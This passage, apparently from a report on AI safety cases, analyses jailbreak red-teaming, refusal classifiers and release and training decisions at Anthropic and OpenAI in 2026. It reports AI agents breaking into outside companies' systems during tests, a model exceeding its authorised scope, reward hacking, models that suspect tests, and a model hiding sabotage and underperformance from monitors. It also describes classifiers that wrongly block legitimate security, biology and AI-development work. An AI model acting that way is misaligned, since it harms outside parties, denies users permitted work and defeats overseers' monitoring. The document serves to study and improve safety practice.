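The evidence on robustness is also limited, because testers found so few serious jailbreaks. At the third system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced one or two serious jailbreaks, so finding one against the final system doesn't show that it is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

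These results still matter for the choice between k = 2 and k = 3. A team can make a classifier block at a lower level of suspicion, which stops more attacks but also refuses more legitimate requests. A better classifier might stop more attacks without refusing more legitimate requests. Before accepting 2.2 million more wrongful refusals a year, the company should find out whether a redesign could reach k = 3 without them. The redesign would require paying for engineers' time and a new red-team test.

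### The cautious tuning of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accepted more refusals from Fable 5, which is for the public, so that it could release the model sooner. The same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, is available as Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer networks. When a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, the system passes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

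Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, extracting stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test its security, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to legitimate users |
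| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Anthropic calls the group of requests blocked as a precaution a "safety margin", whereas the margin in the worked example is an amount of risk. A request gets through only if it looks very clearly safe, so a jailbreak that slightly misleads the classifier will probably unlock only something harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made this group much larger than for any earlier model. It expected the larger margin to frustrate users, but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

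According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure can't be compared with the 0.05% for the newer classifiers, because a session can contain many requests, the safeguards cover more topics, and some of the blocks are correct. An average over all users is also a poor guide to how often the safeguards trigger for security engineers, whose ordinary work resembles what the classifiers look for.

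A blocked user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so wrongly blocking a request does less harm than an outright refusal would. In the system card, the document that describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber evaluations, because the classifiers keep sending requests to Opus 4.8. An attacker who never gets past the classifiers still has Opus 4.8's help, so the writer of a safety case has to include that help in the risk estimate.

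*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, uses Fable 5 as an example of a wider problem. Attack methods have become so strong that developers often have to overcorrect, and their safeguards then catch harmless requests.

Anthropic made the safeguards even stricter in June, after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. During the suspension that followed, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic's tests had shown that weaker models could find the same flaws. If that is right, the new classifier reduced uplift very little and would not be worthwhile by the calculation in the worked example. But that calculation leaves out the cost of keeping a product off the market, and Anthropic developed the classifier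 with the US government while trying to restore access to the model.

Anthropic made a similar choice in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, after rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier, Anthropic reported that about 85% fewer biology requests were going to a weaker model. Questions in areas such as virology and toxicology still go to the weaker model, so professional researchers gained much less from the change than people asking about their lab results.

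The cyber safeguards have also become more precise. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports fewer wrongful blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, although the classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. If that is right, the earlier classifiers were blocking many requests for no gain in safety. A safety case for Fable 5.2 would need red-team results for that model to support the claim that its safeguards are as strong as before.

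Improvements like these depend on users reporting wrongful blocks, and users can only report blocks they know about. Another Fable 5 safeguard limited help with developing advanced language models, and Anthropic had to correct it by making it visible to users. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

### Tuning a system to its tests

If a team's release depends on a test result, the team may improve the result without making the product safer. In the worked example, engineers could train the assistant on transcripts of the red team's attacks. The testers might then take three times as long as without safeguards, while novices using other methods would still take only twice as long. The company would report a margin of 0.12D when the real one was 0.04D.

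Clymer and colleagues guard against this by hiding the test's harmful requests from the team that builds the safeguards, and by not training on the testers' queries except to patch a jailbreak. The exception is reasonable because the company patches jailbreaks in the real product too.

But patching can still distort the results. After months of patches, the same testers may run out of ideas and take longer to get past the safeguards, even if a newcomer with a different approach could do it as quickly as ever. The company could recruit new testers regularly and compare their times with those of the experienced group. If the newcomers are faster, the safeguards have probably become tuned to the experienced group's methods.

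Anthropic's researchers took such precautions. For their automated tests, Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the process that generated variations for training. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe only on conversations from testers whose work was not in the training data. This is a stricter separation, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. But when they combined the probe with a classifier, they chose the weights that did best on that same test set. Equal weights did almost as well, so this probably had little effect on the results, but choosing the weights on a separate set of attacks would have avoided the problem.

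Repeated testing can also produce a false pass, even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose an unsafe version has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the team makes trivial changes and tries five times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The writer should record every attempt in the safety case, including failures, and reserve one set of requests for a final test that the team can run only once.

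Testers can also exploit a test. In Sharma and colleagues' study, testers often scored points by making a harmful question sound innocent, or by getting very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. The researchers judged many of these answers much less useful than their scores implied. Inflated scores make the safeguards look weaker than they are and could lead a company to add refusals it doesn't need.

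A team can also tune its safeguards to the measure of wrongful refusals. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. At that setting, the probe still flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that their classifiers affected refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions. A low refusal rate on general traffic is therefore weak evidence that a system rarely refuses harmless requests from people whose work comes closest to a forbidden subject. The company should test these people's requests separately, as with the 200 questions about bank theft, and also withhold some of the test requests from the engineers.

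## Release approval

When tests show that a model has reached a threshold in the company's safety framework, the framework's condition for release becomes the top claim of the safety case. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The writer of the case has to decide what "sufficiently" means, preferably before the test results arrive. For the company with the small assistant, it means an estimated uplift below 0.15D.

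The writer then links the evidence to a *release candidate*, the exact version of the model and safeguards that the company intends to offer. Developers test many versions before a release, and a good result for one may not hold for the next. If engineers change the candidate after the tests, the writer has to go back to the list of which claims depend on which evidence, as after an update.

After the reviewers report, the decision-maker can approve the release, refuse it, delay it or narrow access. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend any of these except refusal, although demanding safeguards that don't exist yet has the same effect until someone builds them.

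A company that delays a release should write down what evidence would end the delay. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether it released the model because it got that evidence or because it had waited long enough.

### How narrower access changes the argument

In the same framework, OpenAI lists three kinds of claim about malicious users. *Robustness* means they cannot get harmful help out of the model. *Usage monitoring* means the company stops those who do get help before the harm becomes unacceptable. *Trust-based access* means the people given the model will not use it to cause severe harm. Each known route to severe harm has to be covered by at least one of these claims.

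A company that limits a model to fewer customers relies less on robustness to jailbreaks and more on trust in those customers, so it needs different evidence. Jailbreak tests are little help in judging whether a trusted customer's employees keep their passwords safe.

The code-running tool that the company wanted to add to its assistant raised the estimated uplift from 0.11D to 0.20D, so the company can't offer it to everyone. It could instead offer the tool only to organisations whose identity it has checked. If experts estimate that one in ten of the novices who attempt to cause harm would get such an account, the uplift is 0.9 × 0.11D + 0.1 × 0.20D, or about 0.12D, and the release passes.

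The safeguards are no better than before. The release passes because of a new claim, that the identity checks keep out nine attackers in ten. The company needs a separate team to test that claim by trying to obtain accounts. By the same formula, the uplift stays within the limit until about 44% of the novices get in. This assumes that those who get in are typical, but someone prepared to work for six months is more likely to steal an account than someone who gives up after one month. If all the six-month novices and nobody else got in, only 20% of the novices would have access, but the uplift would be 0.16D and the release would fail.

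The approval covers only the customers named in the scope. If the sales department later wants to open the tool to everyone, it needs a new decision. Under OpenAI's framework, a significant change in the terms of release, such as letting customers fine-tune the model, requires a new assessment if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply.

### What the companies' documents contain

OpenAI's advisory group receives two internal reports, a Safeguards Report and a Capabilities Report. The Safeguards Report is closer to a safety case. The Capabilities Report is mainly a set of test results. OpenAI chooses "indicative thresholds" for the scores in advance, but when a model scores above one, the group still has to judge whether it has reached the capability level.

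OpenAI's public *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a summary of the internal Safeguards Report for that model. The summary describes the threats, safeguards and test results, and states that OpenAI's leadership found the safeguards sufficient. It does not estimate the remaining risk or explain how the test results support that finding.

Anthropic's risk reports, which became central to its policy in 2026, contain an argument. In the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic set out claims that together support a conclusion about risk, so METR could rate them one at a time.

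Google DeepMind's framework provides for "safety case reviews" before the company externally launches a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. Such a review should show how the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A particular review may not do this despite its name, so each one has to be judged by its text.

| Document | Main contents | Does it argue that the evidence suffices? |
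|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Capabilities Report | Test results and notes on interpreting them | No, the advisory group makes that judgement |
| OpenAI's Safeguards Report | Routes to harm, safeguards, their effectiveness, remaining risk | It should contain most of the argument |
| OpenAI's system card | Results, and a summary of the Safeguards Report | It gives the conclusion without the steps |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 report (2025) | Criteria, threats, safeguards, tests, overall finding | Yes |
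| Anthropic's risk reports | Claims about risk, with evidence for each | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's safety case reviews | Analysis of how the company has reduced a risk | It should, by definition |

### The argument of Anthropic's ASL-3 report

The fullest early example is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, published in redacted form in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was a set of protections that Anthropic's policy required once the company could no longer rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The report has the parts of a safety case, although Anthropic did not call it one.

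The top claim came from the policy, which required the safeguards to make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" these abilities. The policy broke this requirement down into seven criteria.

| Criterion | What Anthropic offered in support |
|---|---|
| Threat modelling | A summary; the details are internal |
| Defence in depth | Refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, ways of learning about jailbreaks that get past both |
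| Red-teaming | Human tests of earlier classifiers, automated and human tests of the new ones |
| Rapid remediation | Experiments on patching |
| Monitoring | A list of changes to watch for, and a reassessment at least once a year |
| Trusted users | Manual checks on customers exempt from the classifiers |
| Third-party environments | Internal documents only |

Anthropic then had to define "robust". It decided that it could not set a numerical target because nobody had the real-world statistics needed to calculate the risk. Instead, it interpreted the standard as a requirement to identify the most likely routes by which AI could help someone obtain and use such a weapon, and to put significant obstacles on those routes. Anthropic acknowledged that stricter readings were possible, such as guarding against unlikely routes too or blocking the likely ones completely, but rejected them because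 their drawbacks would be out of proportion to their benefits. Much of the argument depends on this interpretation, since it is far easier to show that there are significant obstacles than to show that the risk is low.

After consulting outside experts, Anthropic assumed that a non-expert attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Such an attacker would need a jailbreak that worked on most questions in the field and still produced detailed, correct answers. Anthropic therefore had to show that such jailbreaks were hard to find and unlikely to last.

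Its best evidence came from a public competition with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Those four each took at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The last question alone took each of them at least three hours.

Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. It scored each answer for the details that an unguarded model usually gives. Summed over the eight questions, the jailbroken answers' average scores were about 69% of the unguarded model's. Anthropic noted that part of the gap comes from the test's design, because testers moved on as soon as they reached the passing score. It described the unguarded model's scores as consistently much higher, but on one question the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, at 4.8 points against 4.4.

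Anthropic planned to release smaller classifiers than those used in the competition and had set them a lower target for wrongful refusals, so they might have been weaker. To connect the competition results to the release candidate, Anthropic ran the candidate on attacks collected during an earlier bug bounty. The candidate blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. In another test, Anthropic disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak techniques to produce about 10,000 examples. The candidate blocked 99.7% of these.

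These results support the claim that the new classifiers were at least as good as the old ones against familiar attacks. They are weaker evidence about attacks designed for the new classifiers after release. Anthropic's other red-teaming had found several methods that extracted relevant information. Most of the answers these methods produced were badly degraded, though the degree varied, and Anthropic had fixes available for every method.

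The classifiers also had to cover the right subjects. They blocked all the material from an internal trial on planning an attack, but only 64.6% and 72.3% of two public test sets. Anthropic had not expected them to block everything in the public sets, because the makers of those sets had left out the most dangerous questions.

In the final step, Anthropic considered seven versions of the threat. It thought the most important was a jailbreak that anyone could find by searching the internet. It expected that highly effective ones would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It judged the other versions unlikely:

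- An attacker finds a private jailbreak or buys one.
- An attacker exploits a trusted customer's exemption.
- Someone steals the model's weights, and either uses them or makes an unguarded copy widely available.
- An attacker learns enough from questions that look harmless.

Anthropic concluded from this that its safeguards met the standard. It was less confident about attackers who needed only a little help, or who chose a kind of weapon the classifiers were not designed for.

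If jailbreaks are available one day in every five to ten, a novice could use them on 18 to 36 days over six months. Making three requests on each of those days would produce 54 to 108 answers, which fits Anthropic's own description of what an attacker needs. The limited availability of jailbreaks would therefore slow a patient novice down without stopping him. The argument also depends on the claims that jailbroken answers are worse and that Anthropic would notice and respond if jailbreaks were available more often than it expected.

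Outsiders could follow this reasoning and find its weak points, which they cannot do with a list of scores. But they could not check the detailed threat models or the arrangements for other companies' platforms. Without a numerical target, Anthropic could not say how large its margin was.

### What came after the ASL-3 report

Anthropic had already published three sketches of safety case components in November 2024, for more capable models that might be able to carry out sabotage. One relied on examining the model's internal workings, another on controls that would work even if the model were hostile, and the third on an analysis of what its training had rewarded. The models were hypothetical, and Anthropic did not use the sketches to approve a release.

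The sabotage risk reports of 2025 and 2026 applied this kind of reasoning to real models. When Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, it made risk reports one of the main documents. In the ASL-3 report, Anthropic had asked whether its safeguards met a standard it had set earlier, whereas in the sabotage reports it argues for a level of risk, such as "very low but not negligible". Stating the level of risk is more informative, but somebody still has to decide whether that level is acceptable, and readers can no longer compare it with a requirement that the company wrote before it had the model.

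### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on them from a general instruction. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand its tests and slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

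On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

OpenAI had strong evidence of Astra's hacking abilities. Its experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, without suggesting how. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the normal protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in 12 more hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI took the more cautious view of the two sets of results and classified Astra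 as Critical.

The standard the safeguards had to meet is less clear. The April 2025 framework set none for the Critical level. OpenAI wrote there that it would halt further development until it had specified one, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In mid-August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was still preparing a new version. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards had to stop malicious users from exploiting Astra's abilities, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took without permission, but it did not say how reliably they had to do either.

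The second requirement had become more urgent in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this incident and the first evidence about Astra as the two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards.

On misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra without classifiers refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the attacks came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. Four private red-teaming companies looked for jailbreaks that would get the model to give forbidden help without making it less capable. They found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though OpenAI let them see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own automated search did find new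 jailbreaks that got the model to help exploit software flaws, and OpenAI added protections against them and continued testing.

To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and added a tempting way to cheat by breaking into surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

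Two findings call for caution about these results. In simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of its good behaviour may have been due to that suspicion. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. This directly weakens the argument, because monitoring was OpenAI's second layer of defence. OpenAI replied that the findings came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

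Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A case red team would have wanted that sentence in the version that went to the decision-maker. The internal report may have included it, since that report contains more than the public one.

OpenAI restricted access as well as adding safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would at first have access to the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to offer some of these functions later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders whose identity it has checked. The system card shows how different the two versions are.

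| Task | Completed with standard access | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw | 2.4% | 92% |
| Attacking a system in order to test it | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The standard version and Daybreak Blue are in effect two releases, and each needs its own safety argument. For the standard version, OpenAI has to show that people cannot get access to the abilities it has blocked. Daybreak Blue makes those abilities available, so its argument depends on who the users are and whether anyone can steal their accounts. This is why OpenAI requires users to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. A jailbreak of the standard version would undermine only the first argument, and a stolen Daybreak Blue account would undermine only the second.

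The safety case should also cover the product through which people use the model. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions can pause a conversation in ChatGPT, but it does not cover one of the older interfaces for software developers. On another, it can raise an alert for some requests but cannot stop the conversation. OpenAI says it left the first interface uncovered because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. That reason is sensible, but a safety case would have to list it as an assumption, because a later change to the interface could make it false.

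Astra's release therefore depended on OpenAI's leadership finding the safeguards sufficient, based on an internal report that outsiders have not seen. There is no sign that OpenAI had a complete safety case, and more than three weeks later it still described one as an aspiration.

### A shelved release and two releases with known jailbreaks

OpenAI made the opposite decision about Astra's successor. At the end of September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

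OpenAI had relied on this property a month earlier. *Path to Astra* says that OpenAI's work on Astra's alignment had focused on respect for safety restrictions and on staying within authorised scope. The new model lacked this property, so the same argument did not work for it. Much less evidence is public for GPT-6.1 than for Astra, and it is not known whether OpenAI wrote a safety case for it. But the reported reason is that a specific claim turned out to be false, which is the kind of reason a safety case should produce.

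AISI found jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before their launches, but both companies still released the models. Neither company is known to have based its decision on a safety case.

The Astra system card contains later evidence that GPT-5.5's own refusals could have contributed little to a safety case. On the jailbreaks that OpenAI assembled for Astra, GPT-5.5 refused 57% of the cyber requests and about 12% of the most serious biological ones. OpenAI notes that it designed these attacks to defeat earlier models, so the results exaggerate GPT-5.5's weakness. Even so, a safety case for GPT-5.5 would have had to depend mainly on classifiers, monitoring and account bans. A case for Fable 5 could have used the large safety margin in its cyber classifiers as evidence.

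Both decisions are defensible. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so a company that refused to release anything with a known jailbreak would either release nothing or stop inviting AISI to test its systems. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them hard to find. In the worked example, the damage from a jailbreak depended on how long it took to find and how long it kept working.

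It is risky for a company to decide how serious a jailbreak is after learning that one exists and announcing the launch date. OpenAI's method of rating severity offers some protection. Testers first check whether the jailbreak unlocks anything the policy forbids, then measure how much of its capability the jailbroken model retains. The protection would be stronger if the company also specified in advance, in the safety case, which rating would block a release.

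### Commercial pressure

Critics object that companies will decide to release a model before they write its safety case. A company that has spent billions on a model needs to sell it, they argue, so its employees will choose the tests, assumptions and wording that allow its release. On this view, most safety cases will be the "paper safety" that Feakins, Habli and Morgan warn about.

Some of the public evidence for this is thin. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Automated tests can be faster without being worse, so a shorter review proves little by itself. In Fortune (2025), Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused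 on chasing revenues" when it gave less weight to deception in the same revision. He was discussing the framework, not a release, and another researcher in the article thought the change reasonable.

The companies' own documents are better evidence. Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard, chose a lenient reading of it and then concluded that it had met the standard. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and, in the same announcement, that a new round of red-teaming was still under way. The earlier tests may have been enough, with the new ones serving as an extra check, but if the new tests could not have changed the decision, they were not part of the argument for it.

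OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that revenue always settles whether a model is released. If it did, OpenAI would have released the model or found narrower terms on which to sell it. It is less clear how much weight this evidence deserves. OpenAI had less to lose by waiting because it already had Astra on the market, and after the Hugging Face incident, another model that exceeded its authority would have been especially embarrassing. The decision shows that a bad test result can stop a release when the developer can tolerate the delay, but not what would happen if a competitor were ahead.

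Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a serious argument for the change. If the most careful company stops while the others continue, the total risk may hardly fall, and that company loses its influence. But the change also weakens the safety case as a basis for decisions. Presuming that a system is unsafe matters only if failing to overturn that presumption has consequences. Without the pledge, Anthropic's leaders can learn from a failed case that the risk is too high and still go ahead. They might still stop, and the risk reports would at least make it harder for them to claim that they did not know.

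OpenAI also has a clause about competitors, which lets it lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another company has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The condition about overall risk will often be easy to meet on paper, because a dangerous model that is already available makes another one seem to matter less. The public announcement is probably the more effective restraint.

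Pressure may also affect the choice between refusing a release and narrowing it. Narrower access lets a company sell something now and widen the terms later, one customer group at a time. Each small step needs only a small addition to the safety case. Buhl and colleagues propose that a company commit in advance not to deploy without an approved case. This would help if the commitment covered every widening of access as well as the launch. Outsiders could judge the objection much better if companies published how often their reviewers advised against a release and what the decision-maker did each time.

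## Decisions to start, pause and resume training and internal use

OpenAI was testing its agents internally when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a safety case written for a release would not have covered them. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

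Proposals to require a safety argument before release predate these incidents. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they counted training and fine-tuning as development. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

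### What changes before a model is finished

Most of the concern is about *reinforcement learning* (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to teach models to carry out long tasks with tools, so the model may run code and use other software during training.

The model changes throughout the run, so by the time a developer gets test results for a *checkpoint*, a copy saved partway through, the model will have changed again. A training case therefore has to use evidence from existing versions to argue about later ones, while a release case can rely on tests of the exact version that customers will get. As with a capability buffer, the developer could test a checkpoint, approve the run up to a stated point, and stop there for another review.

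The model's alignment is also less certain partway through a training run. It may have learned *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores without doing what the developers intended, and later training may not have corrected this yet. OpenAI therefore depends more on sandboxes and monitoring during training than after release.

The uplift model is little help here, because it counts attempts by malicious users, while the danger in a training run comes from what the model does on its own. There is also no baseline risk to subtract, so the whole risk results from the decision to train. If the company cancelled the run, this model would not break into anybody's systems.

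Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company with the small assistant trains a successor by RL, and the model tries 20 times to do something seriously outside its permissions. Containment stops 19 attempts in 20, and staff stop nine in ten of the rest before they do damage. The expected number of damaging incidents is 20 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.1 per run. But this assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. A model skilled enough to get past containment may also be good at avoiding notice. If staff stop only half the attempts that get past containment, the expected number rises to 0.5.

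A safety case for training is easier to make in one respect, because a developer can stop a run at any moment and go back to an earlier checkpoint without taking a product away from customers. The case can therefore rely heavily on the claim that staff would notice trouble and stop the run in time. However, stopping the run does not undo damage already done to outsiders.

People disagree about how much of that damage is acceptable. The security researcher Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, described OpenAI's position as "RL must go ahead, and we will try to minimise incidents". Heelan thinks a company should do RL only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure, and that if this is hard to guarantee, that is the company's problem. thezvi would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it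 and did, but he thinks damage without a known upper limit could be a very different matter. Heelan's standard amounts to a risk limit of zero, and no developer could prove that a real containment system meets it. To apply thezvi's standard, the company would need to estimate the worst possible damage, which is probably the hardest number in the safety case to get.

### OpenAI's guidelines for a training case

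OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, while its most capable models were on hold after another incident. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The word "continuing" suggests that the documentation has to remain valid throughout the run.

The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups OpenAI's technical guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring. The middle column below gives the claims that the practices OpenAI listed would have to support in a safety case.

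| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The run does not teach the model to do its tasks by forbidden means | Reviews of the training data by people and AI agents; alignment tests and worst-case stress tests; a measure of how often the model recognises a test |
| Containment | A model that tries to reach systems outside its environment will fail | Attempts to break out, using checkpoints from the run; a record of the repairs |
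| Monitoring | Staff will notice forbidden actions and stop the run before serious harm | The share of known bad actions that the monitors catch; response times; activity records that nobody can alter |

Some of the alignment practices are meant to keep other evidence reliable. A model's good behaviour in tests is less reliable evidence if the model knows it is being tested, so OpenAI wants developers to measure how often this happens and set thresholds that would block progress. OpenAI also wants automated graders not to see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning could learn to hide its intentions, and the people monitoring it would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

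Containment tests are themselves risky because the company asks a capable model to try to escape. OpenAI would therefore do a safety analysis before testing a checkpoint this way. Even if the model fails to escape, the result applies only to that checkpoint, and later ones may be more capable.

OpenAI recommends that monitoring have high *recall*, meaning that it catches a large share of the bad actions that occur. A developer can calculate recall only from the bad actions it knows about, so if a model has found a way to take bad actions unnoticed, the measured recall will be too high.

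The operational guidelines call for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. They also call for written dissents, an account of the remaining risk, and the ability to pause a run or roll it back. thezvi would like the board and members of the technical staff to be able to veto a run too, so that no single level of management holds all the power. He worries that a list of remaining risks will be incomplete.

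OpenAI also wants developers to investigate misalignment incidents, find the root cause and disclose what they learn. thezvi would count an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. If only successful attempts counted, a company with strong containment could record no incidents for a badly aligned model and wrongly cite that record in its safety case as evidence of alignment.

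The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and another model that OpenAI had to withdraw earlier in the year was in internal use. Guidelines limited to training might not have required a safety case for either.

OpenAI still treated full safety cases as an aspiration, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It was also working on a framework to codify the practices. thezvi thought carrying out the whole list of practices would be far better than current practice but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

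### Reviews between research, internal use and release

In its post of 18 November, OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages: research, where models train and work in sandboxes; internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. The question at each stage is whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and for what it can access.

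Moving a model from training to internal use changes the safety argument considerably. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of the post, employees can give a model much more access to the internet, Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. Evidence that the model could not escape a sandbox is of little use once an employee has connected it to the company's systems. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, controls in the surrounding system and live monitoring. The reviewers therefore need strong evidence of alignment before internal use, although less could suffice for the training case.

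These reviews alone do not cover the start of a training run, because research is the first stage, and they would not catch a problem that appears during the run. OpenAI's September guidelines could fill both gaps. In November, OpenAI wrote that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

IT之家 also reports that OpenAI can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of the order. This supports only the last step of the monitoring claim, because somebody first has to notice the problem and give the order.

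### Four decisions in 2026

In the incidents behind these decisions, OpenAI's models acted outside the environments they were permitted to use.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a model built for very long tasks | Some time before 20 July, when OpenAI disclosed it | Several weeks before 20 July, with limited access |
| RL training of its latest models intended for release | For two weeks, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 August | By 18 August |
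| Its largest planned RL run | Before 18 August | 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October, which OpenAI disclosed on 23 October |

NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but IT之家, relaying OpenAI's November post, gives 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That fits only the later date, so NDTV's "2" is probably a typo for "20".

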